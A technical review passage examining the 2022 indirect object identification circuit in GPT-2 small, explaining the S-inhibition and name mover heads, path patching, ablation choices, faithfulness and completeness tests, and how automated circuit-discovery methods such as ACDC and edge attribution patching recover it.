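# The S-inhibition to name mover pathway in GPT-2 small: how the 2022 account has held up

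## The indirect object task and the terms of circuit analysis

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once, in this case Mary. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always ranks that name above the repeated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. The paper called these heads and their connections a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes it as the most studied circuit in any language model.

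The 2022 account centres on four heads, called S-inhibition heads, which write a signal that enters the queries of three later heads, called name mover heads. A query is the vector that determines which earlier words a head draws on. According to Wang and colleagues, the signal turns the name movers away from John, so that they copy Mary to the output. To test whether the signal reaches the name movers through their queries, or whether it has the claimed effect there, one needs some knowledge of how the model computes and how researchers intervene on it.

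### The prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, the unit of text the model processes, so the names always appear at the same positions within a template.

IO (for indirect object) is the name that occurs once, here Mary. S (for subject) is the repeated name, John; S1 is its first occurrence and S2 its second. END is the last token of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

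The names come in two orders. If A stands for IO and B for S, the Mary and John sentence has the order ABBA, where the last letter is the answer. In the order BABA, S comes first. A prompt set needs both orders because if every prompt were ABBA, a model could succeed by always repeating the first name. A third type of prompt, ABC, has three unrelated names and no correct answer, and is used only as a source of replacement activations.

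| Order | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to | none |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses ABB and BAB for the first two orders, leaving off the answer.

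### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 small represents each token of the prompt as a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, then add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Components read from the stream and add their outputs back into it, which is how earlier layers pass information to later ones. The stream itself does no processing. Because the outputs add up, the vector at END before layer 9 is the initial vector plus the output of every component in layers 0 to 8, and a researcher can single out what one of them contributed.

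Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work independently and carry information between positions, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads are labeled by layer and then head number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at END by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total. Most IOI research measures performance by the logit difference:

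logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S) = log [ P(IO) / P(S) ]

The second equality holds because the total cancels, so the logit difference is the log-odds between the two names. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for IO.

The measure has practical advantages over raw probability. It doesn't change when something raises both names' logits equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that most interventions have roughly additive effects on logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and makes them hard to see elsewhere.

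### How one head changes another's attention

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value at each position. The query comes from the position that receives information, and the keys and values come from the positions that may send it. The dot product of a query and a key is their attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, while the values determine what information it moves. In a name mover, the value from a name token produces an output that raises that name's logit.

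Write x for the residual stream at END, W for a name mover's query matrix and k(Mary) for the key at Mary's position. The score for Mary is

score(Mary) = (Wx) · k(Mary)

If an earlier head adds a vector d to the residual stream at END, the score becomes

(W(x + d)) · k(Mary) = (Wx) · k(Mary) + (Wd) · k(Mary)

The last term is the earlier head's whole effect on the score. It can be positive for one name and negative for the other.

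An invented example with queries and keys of two numbers makes this concrete. Let the first number in a key mark the token as a name, and let the second mark its place in the opening clause, positive for the first name and negative for the second. In the ABBA sentence Mary's key is (2, 1) and the key at S1 is (2, −1). A query of (1, 0) matches both names equally well. Now suppose the added vector d shifts the query by (0, 1), or by (0, −1):

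| Query at END | Score for Mary | Score for John | Attention to Mary | Attention to John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), nothing added | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 12% | 88% |

Suppose the name mover adds 4 to a name's logit at full attention. The first shift then raises its contribution to the logit difference from 0 to about 3, even though the copying is unchanged. In a BABA sentence John comes first, so the same shift of (0, 1) would favour John. A useful signal must therefore vary with the prompt, depending on where S1 is or which name S is.

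Real heads in GPT-2 small use queries and keys of 64 numbers, divide the scores by a constant, and spread attention over every token up to the current one. Layer normalisation also rescales the residual stream before a head reads it, so the effect of d is not exactly additive. Makelov and colleagues point out that this scaling varies little between examples in a trained model, so the step from residual stream to attention score is close to linear.

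Elhage and colleagues call this interaction Q-composition, or query composition. One head's output changes a later head's query and hence its attention pattern. In K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, which also changes the attention pattern. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes what the later head moves.

In GPT-2, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the keys at IO and S1 cannot reflect the later repetition of John at S2. Any effect of the repetition that shifts a name mover's attention at END from S1 towards IO must therefore come through the query. Experiments are needed to test the rest of the 2022 account, namely which heads supply the signal, what it contains and how much of the behaviour depends on it.

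### Nodes, edges and activation patching

For such experiments, researchers treat the model as a graph. A node is a component, such as a head or an MLP layer, and an edge connects one component's output to one input of another. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives GPT-2 small 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives the stated number of edges. On that count, the pathway from the four S-inhibition heads to the queries of the three name movers has 12 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues treated a head at each token position as a separate node.

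Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt. As *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* lays the method out, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which resembles the first but calls for a different answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation taken from the clean run, and measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

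Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation that was replaced, while patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

Patching a node also differs from patching an edge. If a researcher replaces the output of head 8.6, the new value reaches every later component that reads the residual stream, including the name movers, other heads, the MLP layers and the final logits. If the researcher patches only the edge from 8.6 to the query of 9.9, only that query receives the new value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states formally that patching a node is the same as patching all the edges that leave it. A fall in the logit difference after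 node patching would show that 8.6 matters to the task, but not whether it acts through a name mover's query. Testing query composition directly requires intervening on the edge or on a chosen path through the graph.

### Ablation and the ABC prompts

Ablation, or knockout, is meant to switch a component off. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on one other prompt, so it is activation patching used for removal. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant.

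The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what an ablation removes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a head's output is the sum of a part for the sentence's grammar, a part for the particular names, and a part that marks a name as repeated. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would keep that mark, and the supposedly disabled head would still pass on information needed for the task. No name repeats in the ABC prompts, so their average does not contain the mark. Averaging also reduces the particular names to something like "there is a name here", but it preserves the grammar because the ABC prompts use the same templates.

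Averaging fully preserves information about grammatical roles only if it is done within each template. A given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and an average across both would mix the two roles. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate mean for each template. Resampling from a single ABC prompt also removes the repetition, but it introduces that prompt's names, such as Naomi, instead of an average over many prompts.

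ABC prompts are still used. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses them to locate circuits, with a larger set of 43 templates and 166 names. Researchers still disagree about which replacement value gives the fairest test.

### Why reported accuracies differ

Published figures for GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI range from about 80% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from two definitions of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that the model ranked IO above S in 99.3% of prompts. Two later studies that also compare the names found similar accuracy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports 100% on prompts built from 16 names, with a mean logit difference of 3.73. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.9% to 99.8% for GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture trained from different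 random seeds.

The stricter definition requires IO to be the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. On the test prompts of Makelov and colleagues, IO beat S in about 99% of cases but was the top prediction in only about 91%. In the other 8% or so, the model ranked IO above S but ranked some third token, perhaps "the", above both. Such cases are unsurprising, since the mean probability of IO in the 2022 study was only 49%. They provide little evidence about the S-inhibition heads, whose proposed role is to distinguish one name from the other.

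Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, reported the lowest figure, 79.7% of 300 prompts. They let the model generate text and counted a success only if the first word was IO. They describe the result as in line with the 2022 study, but the 99.3% reported there measures only how often IO scores higher than the other name, which is an easier test. The wording of their prompts also lowered the figure. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Its success rate on those 255 was 92.5%, close to the figure from Makelov and colleagues. With four other random draws of prompts, overall accuracy rose as high as 85.7%.

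| Study | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | IO scores above S | 99.3% |
| *From Correlation to Cause* | IO scores above S | 100% |
| He and colleagues | IO scores above S | 98.9–99.8% (six models) |
| Makelov and colleagues | IO scores above S | about 99% |
| Makelov and colleagues | IO is the top prediction | about 91% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | IO is the first word generated | 79.7% (up to 85.7% on other draws) |

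## What the 2022 study claimed and how it tested the pathway

A person could complete an IOI sentence by listing the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that three main classes of attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out roughly these steps. Duplicate token heads detect at S2 that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads carry that information from S2 to END and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then copy Mary to the output. The circuit also includes four other classes of heads, for a total of 26 heads.

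The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they searched for heads that directly affect a component they had already identified, then examined what the new heads attend to and what they write. They devised a method called path patching for these searches.

### Path patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 7.9 affects the query of name mover 9.9. Ordinary activation patching cannot settle this, because a new output from 7.9 might change 8.6, for example, which might then change the query. Path patching holds the other heads fixed so that only the chosen connection varies. It takes an IOI prompt and a matching ABC prompt, and runs the model four times:

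1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt again, but give 7.9 its output from the ABC prompt. Freeze every other head at its output from the second run, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would form under these conditions.
4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one. Let everything downstream recompute, and compare the logit difference with its normal value.

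Freezing 8.6 in the third run blocks the route from 7.9 through 8.6 to 9.9, so the recorded query reflects only what 7.9 contributes without going through another head. The fourth run measures how much that contribution affects the model's answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Because the third run recomputes the MLPs, a "direct" effect in this method includes routes through MLPs. The output of head 7.9 can pass through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 before it reaches layer 9. A large effect therefore shows that 7.9 influences the query of 9.9 with no other head in between, but not that 9.9's query matrix receives 7.9's output unchanged.

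### From the logits to the name movers

The first search tested each head in turn as the sender, with the final residual stream at END as the receiver. The model computes its logits from this stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally increase the model's preference for IO. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference, so these two normally reduce that preference.

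Wang and colleagues then tested whether the three helpful heads copy names. The heads' average attention weight on IO was 0.59. A head's attention to a name correlated with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. In a further test that bypassed attention, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

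Heads 10.7 and 11.10 behave like name movers with the sign reversed, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. With the sign of the matrices flipped, these heads scored 98% on the copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that such heads help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

### From the queries to the S-inhibition heads

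Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that the name movers depend on. They set aside two of a name mover's three inputs, the values and the keys. The copying tests suggested that the values carry only the token's identity, and IO appears early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little information specific to the task. Both arguments are reasonable, but Wang and colleagues tested neither route. The argument about keys holds for IO and S1, which come before the repetition. It does not hold for S2, which the name movers can also attend to, because the key and value there could mark John as a repeated name.

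That left the queries at END, so the second search took each earlier head in turn as the sender and the name movers' queries as the receivers. Patching from four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly reduced the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers' attention shifted from IO towards S1. They concluded that these heads normally suppress attention to S1, and named them S-inhibition heads. This is the study's most direct evidence of query composition, because the intervention changed only what reached the queries and the attention moved in the predicted direction.

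The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, so any information they carry about the position of S1 must already be present at S2. In a third search, with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, the researchers traced this information to two groups of heads active at S2. Duplicate token heads attend from S2 back to S1. Induction heads, which in other settings continue a repeated sequence, attend from S2 to the token after S1. Previous token heads help them find that token by recording at its position that the token before it was John. When the researchers patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from prompts where S1 stood elsewhere, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. These early heads therefore supply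 information about position, while information about which name is repeated presumably comes from the token at S2. Three further heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, helped through the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the researchers suspected that these heads amplify the same position information.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 |
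| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies by head |

The backup name movers take over much of the copying when the researchers remove the regular ones. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the study in 2023, gives a total of 28 heads, but the full paper lists 26.

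### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. A position signal would carry the location of S1, so that the name movers avoid attending to that position whatever name is there. A token signal would carry the identity of the repeated name, John, so that they avoid attending to John wherever it appears. On an ordinary prompt both signals favour Mary, so their effects can't be told apart.

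Wang and colleagues separated the token signal from the position signal by replacing the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered prompts. For example, the original prompt might name Mary, then John, then John again, while the altered prompt names John, then Mary, then John again. The token signal is still correct because John is still the repeated name, but the position signal now points to the first name, which is Mary in the original prompt. Using random names gives a third option for the token signal, a name that does not occur in the original prompt. Combining the two position signals with the three token signals gives six conditions.

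The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The names in the table's first column are examples, listed in the order they appear in the replacement prompt.

| Names in replacement prompt | Position | Token | Fitted | Measured |
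|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Anna, Paul, Paul | original | random | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Paul, Anna, Paul | inverted | random | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The position signal affects the logit difference more than the token signal does. Inverting the position signal moves the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, depending on the token signal, and this alone makes the model favour John. Inverting the token signal moves it by only 1.8 to 2.2, and the model still favours Mary if the position signal is intact. With both inverted, the model favours John almost as strongly as it originally favoured Mary.

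Wang and colleagues report an average error for the fit of 7% of the baseline. All six measured values lie above the fitted ones, however, so the errors aren't random. Adding a constant of about 0.28 to the formula would cut the average error to about 0.1. This constant would represent a small preference for IO that depends on neither signal and might come from outside these four heads.

The experiment is also limited as evidence for the pathway because the researchers replaced the heads' whole outputs, which reach every later component, rather than only the inputs to the name movers' queries. They chose this method because the later name-copying heads affect one another, and path patching would have frozen those interactions. The coefficients therefore describe the total effect of the four heads by every route. When the researchers inverted both signals, the name movers attended to S1 instead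 of IO, which supports the claimed route. But the experiment does not show how much of the 2.31 or the 0.99 passes through the name movers' queries.

The position signal might give S1's place in the whole prompt or its distance from S2. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues took S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which moved every name further along but kept S1 and S2 the same distance apart. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not depend on absolute position. The researchers preferred to read it as a pointer from S2 back to S1, but in a reply published with their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, they called the evidence for this "quite small". A signal that only distinguished the first name from the second would pass the same test, because within a template the order of the names and the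 distance between S1 and S2 change together.

### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating the whole circuit. All three use F(C), the mean logit difference when everything outside a circuit C is mean-ablated with ABC prompts. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

The researchers chose ABC prompts after making a mistake in earlier versions of the work. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes how they first averaged over IOI prompts. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then seemed to do little harm, because that average preserved the information that a name was repeated.

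The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit's logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone reached about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value. This was a good result for a circuit containing 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions.

But a much smaller circuit, with only 13 heads, did at least as well, with a gap of 0.1. It consisted of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Other measurements in the study suggest why. The small circuit leaves out the backup name movers, most of which help IO, and the negative name movers, which hurt IO, and these omissions can largely cancel out. Removing the two negative heads from the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, well above that of the full model.

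Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that errors can also cancel between prompts. The 2022 score compares the model's average logit difference with the circuit's. If the model gave a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit gave 2 on one and 5 on the other, the averages would match even though the circuit was wrong by 1.5 both times. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommended measuring the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging. This matters in practice here because the model's own logit difference varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean.

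### Completeness

A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the same point with a vote among identical voters, where any majority predicts the result and the remaining voters seem irrelevant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search based on linear estimates can miss such either-or connections entirely.

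Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit to keep resembling the model under damage. For any set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If the model has a spare mechanism outside the circuit, removing the right set of components, K, will disable the circuit but not the model, and the score will be large. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers chose them in three ways. Random sets gave small scores, as did whole classes of components, such as all the name movers. For the third method, the researchers built K one component at a time, looking for a large score, and reached scores as high as 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, which is by coincidence the same percentage as the circuit's faithfulness.

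Removing a handful of heads could make the circuit and the model behave almost as differently as if one of them had lost the ability to do the task. This is the study's strongest evidence against its own circuit. The researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing, because the sets of removed heads mixed several classes. Each of the four published sets contains at least one previous token head and one induction head, but only one set contains an S-inhibition head. Part of the gap may therefore lie in the early steps, before the signal reaches the name movers, but four sets are too few to establish this.

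Tests with random sets and whole classes distinguished the two circuits. The 13-head version looked clearly incomplete, as expected without the backup name movers. In the third search, however, both circuits had similarly large scores.

### Minimality

The last criterion guards against unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that the minimality score

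| F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |

is large. The set K is needed because several heads do similar work, and removing only one of them may change little. Every component passed, although Wang and colleagues set a low bar: the smallest scores were about 1% of the original logit difference.

The scores for the S-inhibition heads are more informative than the pass itself. With all four removed, the circuit's logit difference fell from about 3.10 to 0.24. Restoring a single head brought back part of it:

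| S-inhibition heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| 7.3 only | 0.43 |
| 8.6 only | 0.86 |
| 7.9 only | 0.92 |
| 8.10 only | 1.01 |
| all four | about 3.10 |

Almost all of the circuit's preference for IO thus depends on these heads, with 7.3 contributing much less than the others. Restoring all four heads together gains about 2.86, somewhat more than the 2.26 sum of their individual gains. As in the signal experiment, removing a head removes its effect by every route. The figures also describe the isolated circuit, and in the full model, components outside the circuit might make up for some of the loss.

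### Stricter tests of the same circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered the circuit by tracing paths but, as Miller and colleagues note, evaluated it by removing nodes. Variengien, who co-wrote the study, later tested the paths themselves using causal scrubbing. Paths in the circuit carried the original prompt, and all others carried a prompt from the same template with random names. The logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. In a stricter version, which allowed only direct interactions between heads in the circuit and restricted the inputs to the name movers' keys and values, it was 0.83, or 22%.

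Results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13, but with 100 prompts the uncertainty in the mean is only about 0.2, so noise cannot explain the gap from 87%. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. First, replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage here than averaging. Second, removing only nodes still lets a name mover receive the output of an induction head at S2 directly, a connection the circuit does not include. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the faithfulness score had suggested, but that the result was not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

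Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should match the model so closely that each outperforms the other on about half the prompts. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's. Removing any edge from the circuit should do more harm than removing an edge from a randomly added path. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

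These are demanding standards. The matching test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that did slightly worse on every prompt would fail. The circuit did well on easier tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. Shi and colleagues concluded that published circuits such as this one fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

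### What the study left unexplained

The 2022 study explains how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, but only partly why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. It found three heads that act on the keys at S2, but none with a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small* describes the origin of this attention pattern as distributed, with many components each contributing a little.

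The MLPs are a larger gap, since the circuit consists only of attention heads and Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact when they tested the three criteria. Ablating the first MLP layer alone made the model favour S. Ablating any one of the other eleven had little effect, but ablating all eleven together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but the study did not explain what they do. It also did not examine the role of layer normalisation, or how the induction heads produce a position signal when their known function is to continue repeated text.

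The 2022 study also did not explain differences between prompts. All its results are averages, and in replies to readers of *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the researchers said that different templates might use somewhat different circuits. The meaning of the object could matter too, since one can give a bone to a dog, while a kiss more often goes to a person. They did not analyze prompts that repeat both names, although they used such prompts to make the model fail. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found a small set of heads with direct effects on the logits, but some of these did not attend to IO or S. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in that model.

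### Five separate claims

The 2022 account combines several claims, and evidence against one of them need not count against the others.

1. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 write the signal. This would need revision if other components wrote a signal of similar strength, or if one of the four turned out to contribute almost nothing.
2. The signal acts through the name movers' queries. The four heads could matter just as much to the task and yet exert most of their influence through other heads, through MLPs or directly on the logits.
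3. The signal is mainly about position. The ratio of 2.31 to 0.99 supports this for the heads' total output on the study's templates, but leaves open how the model encodes position and whether each head carries the same mixture.
4. The listed edges suffice. If so, a model that can use only those connections should still perform the task. Variengien's results of 50% and 22% already weigh against a strict version of this claim.
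5. Nothing large is missing. Sufficient edges would not establish this, because the model could contain a second route that does the same work. The incompleteness score of 3.09 suggests that it does contain something of the kind.

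## Whether automated searches find the same edges, from 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which routes to patch, so they could have missed others. An automated search applies one rule to every edge in the model. If the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing the name movers' queries, such a search should keep the 12 edges between them. Researchers have run several automated searches on IOI since 2023, but they judged the results on whole circuits, and none of the main papers reports how many of these 12 edges its search kept. The evidence on the pathway is therefore indirect, and it depends on how each method treats an edge that ends in a query.

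### How ACDC works

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and removes edges, working backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Start at the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with the corrupted value, and measure how much further this moves the prediction from the full model's.
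3. If the prediction moves by less than a threshold, τ, leave that edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for each earlier node until the search reaches the input. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the circuit's probability for every token t in the vocabulary with the full model's:

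D(model ‖ circuit) = Σ P_model(t) × log [ P_model(t) / P_circuit(t) ]

The divergence is zero when the two predictions match. ACDC drops an edge e if

D(model ‖ circuit without e) − D(model ‖ circuit) < τ

so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Each decision depends on which edges the search has already dropped, and this matters when several heads do similar work. Suppose, as an invented case, that a name mover attends only to IO and S, and that each of the four S-inhibition heads adds 1 to the gap between their attention scores. The gap is then 4, and the attention to IO is 0.982. For simplicity, let the measure be the fall in this attention, with a threshold of 0.1. ACDC tests later heads first:

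| Edge tested | Attention to IO before | Attention to IO after | Fall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 8.10 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.029 | drop |
| from 8.6 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.072 | drop |
| from 7.9 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 | keep |
| from 7.3 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 | keep |

Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 contribute equally, but the circuit ends up with only 7.9 and 7.3. If the search tested the heads in the opposite order, the circuit would end up with 8.6 and 8.10. An edge that survives the search matters to the remaining circuit, but a missing edge is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected their results in one experiment, on a different task.

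### What ACDC recovered on IOI

Conmy and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit with 50 prompts from a single template, using ABC prompts as the corrupted ones. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit, and they include S-inhibition heads and name movers. The researchers say the result has three layers of composition, enough to perform the task. This suggests a chain from an early head through an S-inhibition head to a name mover. They published the edges as a diagram, without a separate score for any class of edge.

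This run cannot confirm query composition, however, because it treated each head as a node with a single input, so an edge from 8.6 to 9.9 could end in the query, key or value of 9.9. The simplification let the search finish in 8 minutes, while some of the larger searches took several hours.

The run missed 17 of the 26 heads, including both negative name movers. In one passage, Conmy and colleagues list the previous token heads among the nine that the run found, but in the next they list them among the missing classes. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 brought in both the negative name movers and the previous token heads. The circuit then had 443 of 32,923 edges, a total that implies query, key and value inputs were counted separately. It also included many heads that the 2022 study did not find, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These count as errors when measured against the 2022 circuit, but some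 may be parts that Wang and colleagues overlooked, since their completeness tests showed that something was missing.

The choice of measure changed the result as much as the threshold did. When ACDC searched for a high logit difference instead of a low KL divergence, it found no negative name movers at any threshold. Corrupting an edge from one of these heads raises the logit difference, so the search always favors removing it. Some circuits found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so they misrepresent the model by doing the task more strongly than it does.

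To compare methods, Conmy and colleagues built a reference circuit of 1,041 edges from the 2022 study. They varied each method's threshold and plotted the share of reference edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for a random one.

| Method | Area with KL divergence | Area with logit difference |
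|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing (learns which components to keep) | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance score (ranks components by gradient) | 0.789 | 0.836 |

ACDC thus went from the best of the three to the worst when the measure changed. The areas provide very little evidence about the pathway, though, because the 12 edges from S-inhibition heads to name mover queries make up 1.2% of the reference. Finding all of them rather than none would change the area by about 0.01.

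*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete IOI circuit without human intervention. The original results don't support this. At one threshold ACDC found a clean part of the circuit, and at another it found more of the circuit but also many unexplained heads.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients, which they called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the score is

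score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here z_u is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted one, x_v is the receiver's input, and L is a measure such as the logit difference. The first factor is the change patching would make to x_v. The second is the rate at which L responds to small changes in x_v, measured on the clean prompt. Scoring every edge for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers average the scores over many pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top ones.

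KL divergence cannot be the measure, because a clean run has zero divergence from itself. Zero is the minimum, so every gradient there is also zero.

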